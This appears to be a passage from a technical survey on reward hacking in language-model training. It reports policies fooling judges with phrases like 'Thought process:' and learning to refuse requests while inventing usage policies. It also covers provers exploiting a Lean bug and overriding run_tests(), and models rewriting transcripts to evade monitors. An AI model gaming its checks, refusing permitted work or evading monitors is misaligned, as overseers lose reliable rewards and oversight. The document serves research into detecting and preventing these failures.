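Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges can fail even at comparing a response with a known answer, which should be much easier than looking for errors without one. They were training Qwen2.5-7B with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The judge saw the question, the reference answer and the response, and was told to output YES if the final answers matched and NO if the response was unclear or incomplete.

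During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Afterwards, it answered 94% of 5,000 new questions with only "Thought Process:". Most of its other responses were variants of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten near-empty responses to questions from five benchmarks. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openers including "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None contains an answer, so every YES verdict is an error. The table gives each judge's average error rate and its highest rate for any one response on any one benchmark.

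| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. General-Verifier, a small model built to check answers, had its highest rate with "Thought process:" on AIME problems. An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because on normal responses the large Qwen judge agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (a kappa of 0.88 compared with 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

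The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare their own answer with the reference. Given the pencil problem and the response "Thought process:", such a judge would calculate nine bags, find that this matches the reference, and output YES. Tests that hid the question from the judge support this explanation. The large Qwen judge's average error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On open-ended questions, where a judge may need the question to compare two answers, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

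To fix the fault, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to 160,000 graded responses that another team had used to train a judge. Each added example was the first sentence of a model's solution, labelled NO. A typical one includes the words "we need to find the mode, median, and average" but no answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge trained on the combined data had an average error rate of 0.1% and a highest rate of 2.9%, although none of the ten test responses was in its training data. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90.

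Most of the improvement came from the ordinary grading data, however. The other team's judge, which used the same starting model and only the original 160,000 examples, already had an average error rate of 1.1%. The added openers mainly reduced the highest error rate, which had been 11.5%. All of these figures come from a fixed list of responses, and a policy in training could find other phrases. Phrases similar to the known ones are easy to find. A search for similar sentences turned up "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted on half of the grade-school problems.

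### When the judge reasons first

Most of the judges in those tests had to answer YES or NO at once. Zhao and colleagues also let four of them reason in writing first, and took the majority verdict from five attempts. The large Qwen judge's average error rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the small one's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On grade-school problems, the small judge's error rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. If judges make this mistake because they solve the question themselves, reasoning in writing could make them more prone to it on problems they can solve.

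Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar weakness in small models that check math answers. They tried to fool the checkers with empty characters, garbled text and similar patterns. Every checker that wrote out its reasoning was easy to fool, while those that gave a direct verdict were much harder to fool. Training with a direct-verdict checker showed no sign of hacking.

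Huang and colleagues found that written checks can help. In their main setup, a program first compares the answers by fixed rules, and a model checks only the responses the program rejects. Using an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters for this check raised the policy's accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3%, because the model recognized right answers in unusual formats. After the researchers trained the same model specifically to check answers, it recognized 62% of the right answers that the program had missed on a fixed test set, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. But the policy learned to exploit the trained checker and reached only 55.6% accuracy.

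Reasoning seems to help a judge on general requests that have no reference answer, but it can also make reward hacking harder to notice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as their gold standard, much as Gao and colleagues had used a large reward model. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, some with written reasoning and some without. Policies trained with the judges that didn't write out reasoning followed the familiar overoptimization curve. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored very well with both the judge they were trained with and the gold standard.

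When the researchers read the responses, they found that these policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. This fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a popular benchmark. On that benchmark's creative-writing tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using this strategy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The judging instructions already included a rule against responses written to obtain high scores.

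The reasoning judges had learned from the gold standard's written reasoning, so they may miss the same flaws it does. A high score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence of quality when the two judges reason alike.

### Hacking in the training of critics

A written critique can be wrong even when the verdict is right. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied critics, which are generative graders that read two responses, write down what is wrong with them and name the better one. A critic that guesses will pick the better response half the time. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one 7-billion-parameter critic. Training that rewards only the verdict reinforces flawed critiques along with sound ones.

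When asked directly whether a critique was right, GPT-5 mini judged only 49% correctly in a set of 49 that the researchers had labelled by hand. When it instead measured how well the critique's main points matched those of a human critique, it was right 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore added this similarity to the reward. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 if the critique is similar enough to the human one.

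This trains the critic to maximize the similarity score, so the critic can also hack its reward. The first similarity measure was recall, the share of the human's points that the critic also makes. The critic learned to list too many points, because extra points can raise recall but never lower it. Its reward went up and its accuracy on benchmarks went down.

The researchers switched to the F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of the critic's points that match the human's:

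$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the human makes two points. A critic that lists twenty points, including those two, has recall of 1 but precision of only 0.1, so its F1 score is about 0.18, which is below the 0.5 it must exceed to earn the bonus.

In longer runs, the critic learned to repeat the same critique, which made its responses very long. The similarity reward kept rising while the verdicts got worse. Repetition can raise F1 if the scorer counts every copy. A critic with one matching point and one wrong one has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.5, which just misses the bonus. If it writes the matching point nine times, its precision rises to 0.9 and its F1 to about 0.64. In response, Wang and colleagues told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

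With these fixes, the method produced somewhat better critics. The 7-billion-parameter critic averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% when only the verdict earned a reward. (The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the new critic, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The difference was larger when the critics were used as graders to train a policy. Four other models compared the resulting policies, and the one trained with the new critic won 52% of comparisons against the one trained with the verdict-only critic and lost 39%.

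Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training examples had human critiques. For the rest, the researchers trained another model to predict the reward a critique would earn. When they left this model unchanged, it became less accurate as the critic's writing changed during training. It stayed accurate only when they kept retraining it on the critic's latest critiques, scored against the human ones.

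## Grading whole solutions with rubrics, proof graders and formal checkers

Style, padding and polite openings don't affect the score when a program compares only final answers. But it also gives full marks to a model that reaches the right answer through a bad argument, such as concluding that there are nine bags because there are nine pupils. Training then reinforces the bad argument along with the right answer.

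### Right answers from bad reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied how this happens. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with a reward only for right answers. Four annotators then went through solutions to math problems that had the right answer but unsound reasoning, and sorted the faults into six types:

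| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Suddenly writes $x$ = 1003 after some confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
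| Errors that don't affect the answer | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

In Miracle Steps, the strangest of these, the right answer doesn't seem to follow from the reasoning before it. To find its source, the researchers made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of the problems with other faults. So the model could often reach the answer without the reasoning it wrote down, perhaps because it had memorized the answer before this training. Mang and colleagues say that the link to memorization is only a correlation, and that some answers may be easier to guess.

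Larger models have the same faults. The researchers picked 32 problems on which the small model had reached the right answer only through unsound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, 4 with unsound reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 with unsound reasoning. These problems were an unusually hard test, so the rates of unsound reasoning on ordinary problems are probably lower.

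Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for a related fault in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They count a solution as a shortcut if it replaces the step the problem is meant to test with guessing, numerical search or a formula recalled from memory. A panel of language models flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. On the two harder groups, the share of a model's right answers that used shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

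Some shortcuts are sound reasoning, though. In one problem, the model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near it until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves the answer is right.

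The panel agreed with human experts on about 75% of solutions. It wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones and missed 39% of the shortcuts, and Ren and colleagues therefore call all their rates lower bounds. That doesn't follow for the lower rates. With these errors, false alarms outnumber misses whenever shortcuts make up less than about 30% of solutions, so Gemini's 8.2% could be too high. (The false alarm rate must be much lower on easy problems, where the panel flagged hardly anything.)

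Better evidence comes from telling models not to take shortcuts and letting them decline to answer. Under the strictest instruction, the accuracy of three leading models on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both right and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from answers that the panel considered shortcuts.

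The panel flagged 16% of solutions on one hard physics benchmark and 42% on the mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam, so difficulty alone can't explain the shortcuts. A whole number may be easier to guess and check than a formula, but Ren and colleagues call this a suggestive pattern and make no causal claim. They also tested only finished models, so they can't tell whether rewarding right answers produced the shortcuts. Successive versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts.

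### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good solution, often written for one problem. For the pencil problem, the criteria might be finding the total number of pencils, finding the number given away, subtracting correctly, and dividing the remainder into bags. The argument from nine pupils meets none of them. A rubric grader can compare the solution with the list instead of having to infer what a sound solution needs, as a PRM does.

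Mang and colleagues built their rubric grader in three stages and then trained a policy with it:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem. Its instructions told it to target the known types of fault and to allow any valid method.
2. Gemini scored a range of solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics.
3. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to write an analysis of a solution and predict Gemini's score.
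4. The policy trained with this score, scaled to between 0 and 1, in place of the answer check.

They first tested how well the grader could spot unsound solutions with right answers. Its F1 score was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a PRM and 0.55 for a model given only a description of the fault types. Of the solutions the grader gave 0 points, 98.2% were unsound, but so were 17.6% of those it gave the full 10.

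Training with this grader still helped a lot. After training on answer checks, the model reached a right answer with sound reasoning in at least one of 1,024 attempts on 26.7% of AIME 2024 problems. After training on rubric scores, it did so on 62.6%. Finding one sound solution in that many attempts is much easier than finding one every time, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. However, the rubric-trained model also did better on the three other benchmarks, and with fewer attempts.

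The number of Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer solutions, which give the model more chances to make a small mistake. They argue that the extra length isn't padding, since longer responses were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). This is weak evidence, because harder problems probably lead to both longer responses and more errors. The correlation also doesn't show whether the grader gives extra credit for length on a given problem.

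Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores, and judged which final solutions were sound, so any blind spot it has could affect both the training and the test. The researchers found that its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.90) and did not favor the rubric-trained model. They did not run a version in which Gemini scored solutions without a rubric, so some of the improvement may come from using a strong model as the scorer rather than from the rubrics.

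### How models hack rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two failures. In the first, the judge gives credit for criteria that stronger judges consider unmet, much like the judges that accepted "Thought process:" as an answer. In the second, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric is incomplete. The trained model beat its untrained version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared overall quality without it. The rubrics gave credit for covering every point but did little to penalize wordiness, factual errors and irrelevant material. A response to the pencil problem could meet all four criteria and still include a false claim about the price of pencils.

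A better judge helps with the first failure but not the second. Training can also make a policy fit its rubrics too closely. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), performance outside the training domain rose and then declined, as in Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curve. The paper's method scores a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the policy can't keep optimizing for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

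Such failures are hard to trace in an ordinary run because a judge has several biases at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases in a rubric judge, which let them reproduce the hacking reliably and identify when it began.

### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. For these, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.

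Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on this scale, and the verifier learned to predict their scores. If $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's, the verifier's reward was

$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. This reward has a gap. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because its last step is wrong. A verifier that objects to a perfectly good second step and also gives 0 earns the full reward, so training can reinforce invented faults.

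To prevent this, experts also graded the verifier's written analyses, and a second model learned to judge whether the faults in an analysis were real and justified the score. DeepSeek calls this meta-verification. The verifier's reward was then multiplied by the quality score of its analysis, so inventing faults lowered the reward. The second model's average quality score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. Because the verifier had trained on the second model's feedback, some of the rise may come from learning what that particular model scores highly.

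The prover, which writes the proofs, also had to assess its own work. If the verifier gives the proof a score of $s$, the prover gives it $s'$, and the prover's self-assessment has quality $m$, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

With $m = 1$, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
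| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fault that the verifier has found always earns more reward than denying it. An empty proof with an honest score of 0 could earn 0.24, but so could an honest account of a failed attempt, and the attempt might succeed. Unlike the minimum step score, this reward therefore doesn't favour saying nothing. But it measures honesty against the verifier's assessment, so if the verifier misses a fault, the prover earns the full reward for calling the proof correct and less for pointing the fault out.

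The verifier must therefore keep up as the prover improves. DeepSeek alternated between training the two, and used the prover's new proofs as training material for the verifier. Experts labelled these at first, but in the last two rounds an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, several further checks vote on whether the fault is real.
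3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this vote, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

This works because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and the verifier is more likely to find a real fault over several attempts. As with *ScalePRM*'s majority votes, though, if all the analyses miss the same kind of fault, the next verifier learns to miss it too. DeepSeek found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

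The strongest evidence comes from human marking of competition problems. For each problem, the final model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts then marked the highest-scoring proof. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Training against a grader of written reasoning therefore didn't ruin the model's ability to write correct proofs. However, the scores reflect the whole system, so they don't show how much the second check contributed.

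### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof checker avoids judgment of this kind altogether. Lean, the best known in AI research, is a programming language in which people and models write mathematics as code. Here is a tiny proof, adapted from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026):

```
theorem swap_sides (x y : Nat) (same : x = y) : y = x := by
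  exact same.symm
```

The first line states the theorem that if $x$ and $y$ are natural numbers and $x = y$, then $y = x$. The second line proves it by reversing the assumption $x = y$, which the first line calls `same`. Longer proofs use commands called tactics, which Lean expands into elementary inferences. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks every inference, so a proof that relied on 72 − 45 = 37 would fail. Confident wording has no effect on the kernel, and extra correct steps earn no extra credit.

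In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models to write Lean proofs, with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it didn't. One example in their paper runs to several hundred lines and concerns a 1992 Olympiad problem. The task is to prove that the only whole numbers $1 < p < q < r$ for which $(p-1)(q-1)(r-1)$ divides $pqr - 1$ are 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 15.

Some of the model's ordinary-language reasoning before the code is wrong. It states that $pq + pr + qr$ is at least $4p + 4q + 4r$, but for 2, 3 and 4 these are 26 and 36. Later it arrives at $(3q-6)(4r-8) = -47$, where the right-hand side should be 20. Both errors occur in cases that have no solutions, so the conclusions are true and a reader could easily miss the mistakes. The Lean proof uses neither claim and rules out these cases in other ways.

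Lean requires a valid argument for every case, however long the proof is, but it checks only the code. The model can therefore earn the full reward after faulty reasoning in ordinary language, as long as the code is sound. Early in training, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for including every planned intermediate result in the final proof, but this checked only that the plan and the proof had the same structure.

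### Wrong theorems and added assumptions

The kernel verifies that a proof proves the formal statement, but someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the translation can be wrong. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined 13 versions of five Lean problem sets, about 10,000 problems in all. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof of a defect. Many versions overlap, so these figures count some problems several times.

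Subtraction often causes trouble. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, because there are no negative numbers. One problem asks for a proof that every number of the form $a^2 + 1$ also has the form $b^2 - 4b + 5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers. This is true, since $b = a + 2$ always works. But in the Lean version, $b^2 - 4b$ becomes 0 for $b$ = 1, 2 and 3, so the second expression can never equal 2, which is the value of $a^2 + 1$ when $a = 1$. The Lean statement is therefore false, and no prover can prove it.

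Other mistakes make a theorem too easy. One problem about repeating words assumed that no number smaller than $N$ is a period of the word. Zero is smaller than $N$, and shifting a word by zero places always leaves it unchanged, so no word meets the condition. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a prover could "prove" the theorem without doing any of the mathematics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe how an AI system called Aristotle solved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the formal statement until the system found a trivial proof.

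A prover can also succeed by adding an assumption. Lean lets users declare axioms, which it accepts without proof, so a prover can submit a worthless proof that cites the desired result as an axiom. The audit found 199 unsound axioms in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), researchers examined code from a prover that had learned to hack its reward and found nine ways of cheating. They now compare the structure of each proof with the original problem to check that the prover hasn't changed what it was supposed to prove.

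### The DeepSeek prover and a Lean bug

DeepSeek's own results include proofs that passed because of a software fault. Ren and colleagues reported that their 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 Putnam problems that the 671-billion-parameter model did not. They presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning, and noted that the small model often used commands for cardinal numbers, which describe the sizes of sets. The paper prints two of these proofs, and both contain the command `apply?`.

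The `apply?` command makes Lean search its library for a useful result. If it remains in the finished proof, it leaves a gap, as does `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing argument. One of the two problems asks for a proof that $ab \le n$ for certain matrices. The model rewrote both sides as cardinal numbers, which left essentially the same inequality to prove, and put `apply?` there, so the proof is missing its central argument.

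Lean normally warns about such a gap. But in version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, the cardinal numbers could trigger a second error that stopped Lean before it issued the warning or sent the theorem to the kernel. Lean reported no errors, so the proof counted as correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three proofs of this kind among DeepSeek's results, two for Putnam problems and one for an easier benchmark. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0.

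A DeepSeek prover exploited a fault in Lean, in the sense that it got credit for incomplete proofs. Training probably taught it to do this. Both main stages of DeepSeek's training favoured proofs that Lean accepted, so either could have reinforced the exploit once it appeared. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that this is why the small model beat the large one on problems with cardinal numbers. The finished proofs fit that explanation, but they can't show when the model began using the exploit or how many of the 13 solutions depended on it.

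Searching the code for `sorry` doesn't catch these proofs, because the word never appears there. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another attempt by the same model, on a 1997 Putnam problem, that passed such a search. But when the researchers asked Lean to list every axiom the proof used, the list included the one that stands for a missing argument.

In the DeepSeek case, the theorem never reached the kernel, but the kernel can have bugs too. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug in version 4.32.1 that an OpenAI model had helped find, and three more bugs in version 4.34.0 that were found through AI testing. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a contradiction in two ways, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Rechecking important proofs with an independent program reduces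 this risk, because a false proof would then have to exploit a bug in both programs.

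## Marking reasoning for unwanted thoughts

Process reward models, rubric graders and Lean all check whether reasoning is sound. A grader can also penalize unwanted thoughts, for instance by lowering the score of any response in which the model considers cheating.

In the pencil problem, the model can avoid a penalty for the invalid step 72 − 45 = 37 by subtracting correctly, which also fixes the solution. Suppose the model instead writes, "The program only checks the final number, so I'll guess." That sentence may well be true. The developers object to the guessing, but a penalty for the unwanted thought depends on the sentence, so the model can avoid it by leaving the sentence out and still guessing.

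This matters because developers use other models, called monitors, to search a model's chain of thought for signs of cheating or deception. A monitor is useful only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, so some developers try to exclude the chain of thought from the reward.

### Exposed reasoning at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had such a policy. In a December note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report published with the model), Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. Four months later, in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office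 work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Exposing a model's reasoning to a grader changes training only if the reward depends on that reasoning. A program that checks the total in a spreadsheet gives the same reward regardless of the model's reasoning, and some readers of the disclosure argued that most of the affected tasks were graded this way. But in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which are graders trained to predict which responses people prefer. A preference model might give a lower score to a response whose reasoning mentions cutting a corner, even if nobody had instructed it to look for that.

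*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, lists two earlier incidents. (CoT is short for chain of thought.) A separate error in Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Graders also saw the reasoning of the older Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had no clear position on whether to prevent this.

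More leaks came to light afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave new estimates of the share of episodes that had leaked reasoning and that the models had trained on. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in a commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026):

| Model | Episodes with leaked reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
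| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the original 8%, perhaps because the new estimate leaves out episodes that never entered training. Mowshowitz calls all these figures lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were gone before it found more. According to a news item from the brokerage Webull, new controls are meant to bring the rate below 0.1%.

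### What the company concluded

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thought the error could plausibly have had some effect on the model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down, or to keep a secret while writing.

When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase, the model solved the problems just as well, so it wasn't relying on any meaning hidden in the exact wording. Results were less reassuring on SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a secret side task without detection. In attempts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. A similar in-house test showed no consistent change from Opus. Anthropic concluded that the model's ability to avoid detection was still low, and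 said it had moderate confidence in its monitoring.

The rise to 3.8% can't be attributed to the leak, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors. By August, though, according to Mowshowitz, the company had come to believe that the leaks had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

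Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a full and accurate account of how it reasons, and its safety case did not assume one. The company makes the weaker claim that if a topic is missing from the written reasoning, the model probably isn't doing long, step-by-step thinking about it, because all of that thinking would have to happen inside a single pass through the network. If that is right, a monitor could easily miss a quick decision but would have a better chance of noticing an elaborate plan.

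Two less direct influences could also shape the reasoning, even without leaks. First, Mythos Preview began by imitating transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Second, it sometimes writes text that resembles its private reasoning in replies to users. Graders score those replies, and the habits this scoring reinforces may carry over to the private reasoning.

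Anthropic's alternative is to penalize actions. After early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless measures in internal use, the company added training tasks that tempt the model to exceed its permissions or destroy things in its way. These tasks reward the model only for avoiding the bad behavior, not for finishing the job, so it has no reason to look for a more covert way of doing the same thing.

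The company also says it doesn't train directly against the monitors that watch its training runs. In a test that suggests why, it asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of known reward hacks so that a monitor would be less likely to detect them. After a single attempt, the monitor still flagged every hack often enough to count as a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. A training run against the monitor would allow far more than 50 attempts. When the company later built a classifier to watch its riskier training tasks, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

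### Redwood's criticism

Redwood mainly criticizes Anthropic's process. Anthropic meant to keep the reasoning out of the reward but failed, then failed again after finding the first error in Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that such mistakes will become more likely as AI systems take over more of the development work, and more dangerous as the models become more capable. However, monitoring the chain of thought was not central to Anthropic's safety case, and Redwood doesn't treat these incidents as typical of the company's safety work. It also credits Anthropic with disclosing enough for outsiders to criticize.

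The larger error should have been easy to catch. Redwood estimates that someone who read the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes would probably have noticed it. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is

$$0.92^{100} \approx 0.0002$$

or about 1 in 4,000. For the earlier error, which affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of success. Redwood suggests an automatic test as well: change the chain of thought, leave the rest of the episode alone, and see whether the reward changes. It puts the cost of a fairly reliable process at a couple of person-weeks, though it calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. An audit before the first training run is also harder than these numbers imply, because a representative sample of episodes may not exist yet.

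One Redwood researcher doubts that the accidents are the main reason Claude models leave things out of their reasoning, and guesses that carry-over from scored replies matters more. If so, preventing every such accident would still leave much of the problem in place.

### Penalizing a response or leaving it out

When a monitor flags a response during training, the developer can subtract a penalty from its reward or exclude the response from the update. An open-source benchmark compared the two options on Qwen3-4B, a small model, using medium and hard programming problems.

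The researchers left a loophole in the training setup. A function called `run_tests()` checked each solution, and the model could replace that function with its own. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of responses. With no intervention, it discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 GRPO updates, and by the end it was passing off failed solutions this way 79% of the time. The researchers ran each version of the experiment three times.

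None of the monitors read a chain of thought, because the researchers had switched off the model's reasoning mode. The most accurate monitor ran the code against the real tests. Another was a probe, a small classifier that read the model's internal activations. The third was Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the problem and the response and was told to judge the code and ignore what the comments said about it. The results therefore concern penalties on observed cheating and apply to penalties on thoughts only by analogy.

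| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Penalty | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | About 80% (with the penalty) | 0% hacking | Hacking took over one run of three |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 50% | Some protection | Hacking took over two runs of three |

With the perfect monitor, both methods produced models that programmed better than models trained without the loophole, though the researchers couldn't fully explain why. A little hacking still occurred with exclusion because the monitor flagged only responses that failed the real tests. A response that solved the problem and also replaced the test function stayed in training and earned a full reward, so the model learned to replace the function more often.

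Haiku protected surprisingly well for a monitor with 50% accuracy, because it caught roughly 85 to 95% of the hacks and most of its errors were false alarms. The false alarms still did harm, because a penalty on an honest solution discourages everything in it, including the good code, while exclusion only wastes the response. At equal monitor accuracy, exclusion preserved coding skill slightly better, by 2.3%. With either method, less accurate monitors left the model worse at coding.

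The researchers also made artificial monitors by reversing some of the perfect monitor's verdicts. With a penalty from a monitor that was 90% accurate, hacking still averaged 15%, because it took over one of the three runs. The size of the penalty may help to explain this. Let $R$ be the reward for passing, $P$ the penalty, $q$ the share of hacks that the monitor flags and $f$ the share of honest responses that it flags by mistake. A hack earns $R - qP$ on average and an honest failure earns $-fP$, so the hack scores lower only if

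$$P > \frac{R}{q - f}$$

For a hack to earn less on average than an honest failure, $P$ must exceed $1.25R$ if the monitor is right 90% of the time about both kinds of response, and $2.5R$ if it is right 70% of the time. The researchers set $P$ equal to $R$. With the 90% monitor, an honest correct solution then earns $0.9R$ on average, a hack $0.1R$ and an honest failure $-0.1R$. The model therefore earns the most from correct solutions where it can find them, but on problems it can't solve, it still earns more by hacking than by failing honestly.

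Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with exclusion and one with a penalty. In runs where hacking became common, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to finish. These runs were too few to establish whether the model had learned to exploit the monitor's weaknesses, but penalties clearly don't remove that risk.

### Tying the answer to the reasoning

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues argue that developers can train against a monitor safely if they also reward the model for reasoning that predicts its answer. They add that leaving the reasoning alone isn't guaranteed to be safe either, because in their experiments the reasoning sometimes became misleading even when it wasn't penalized.

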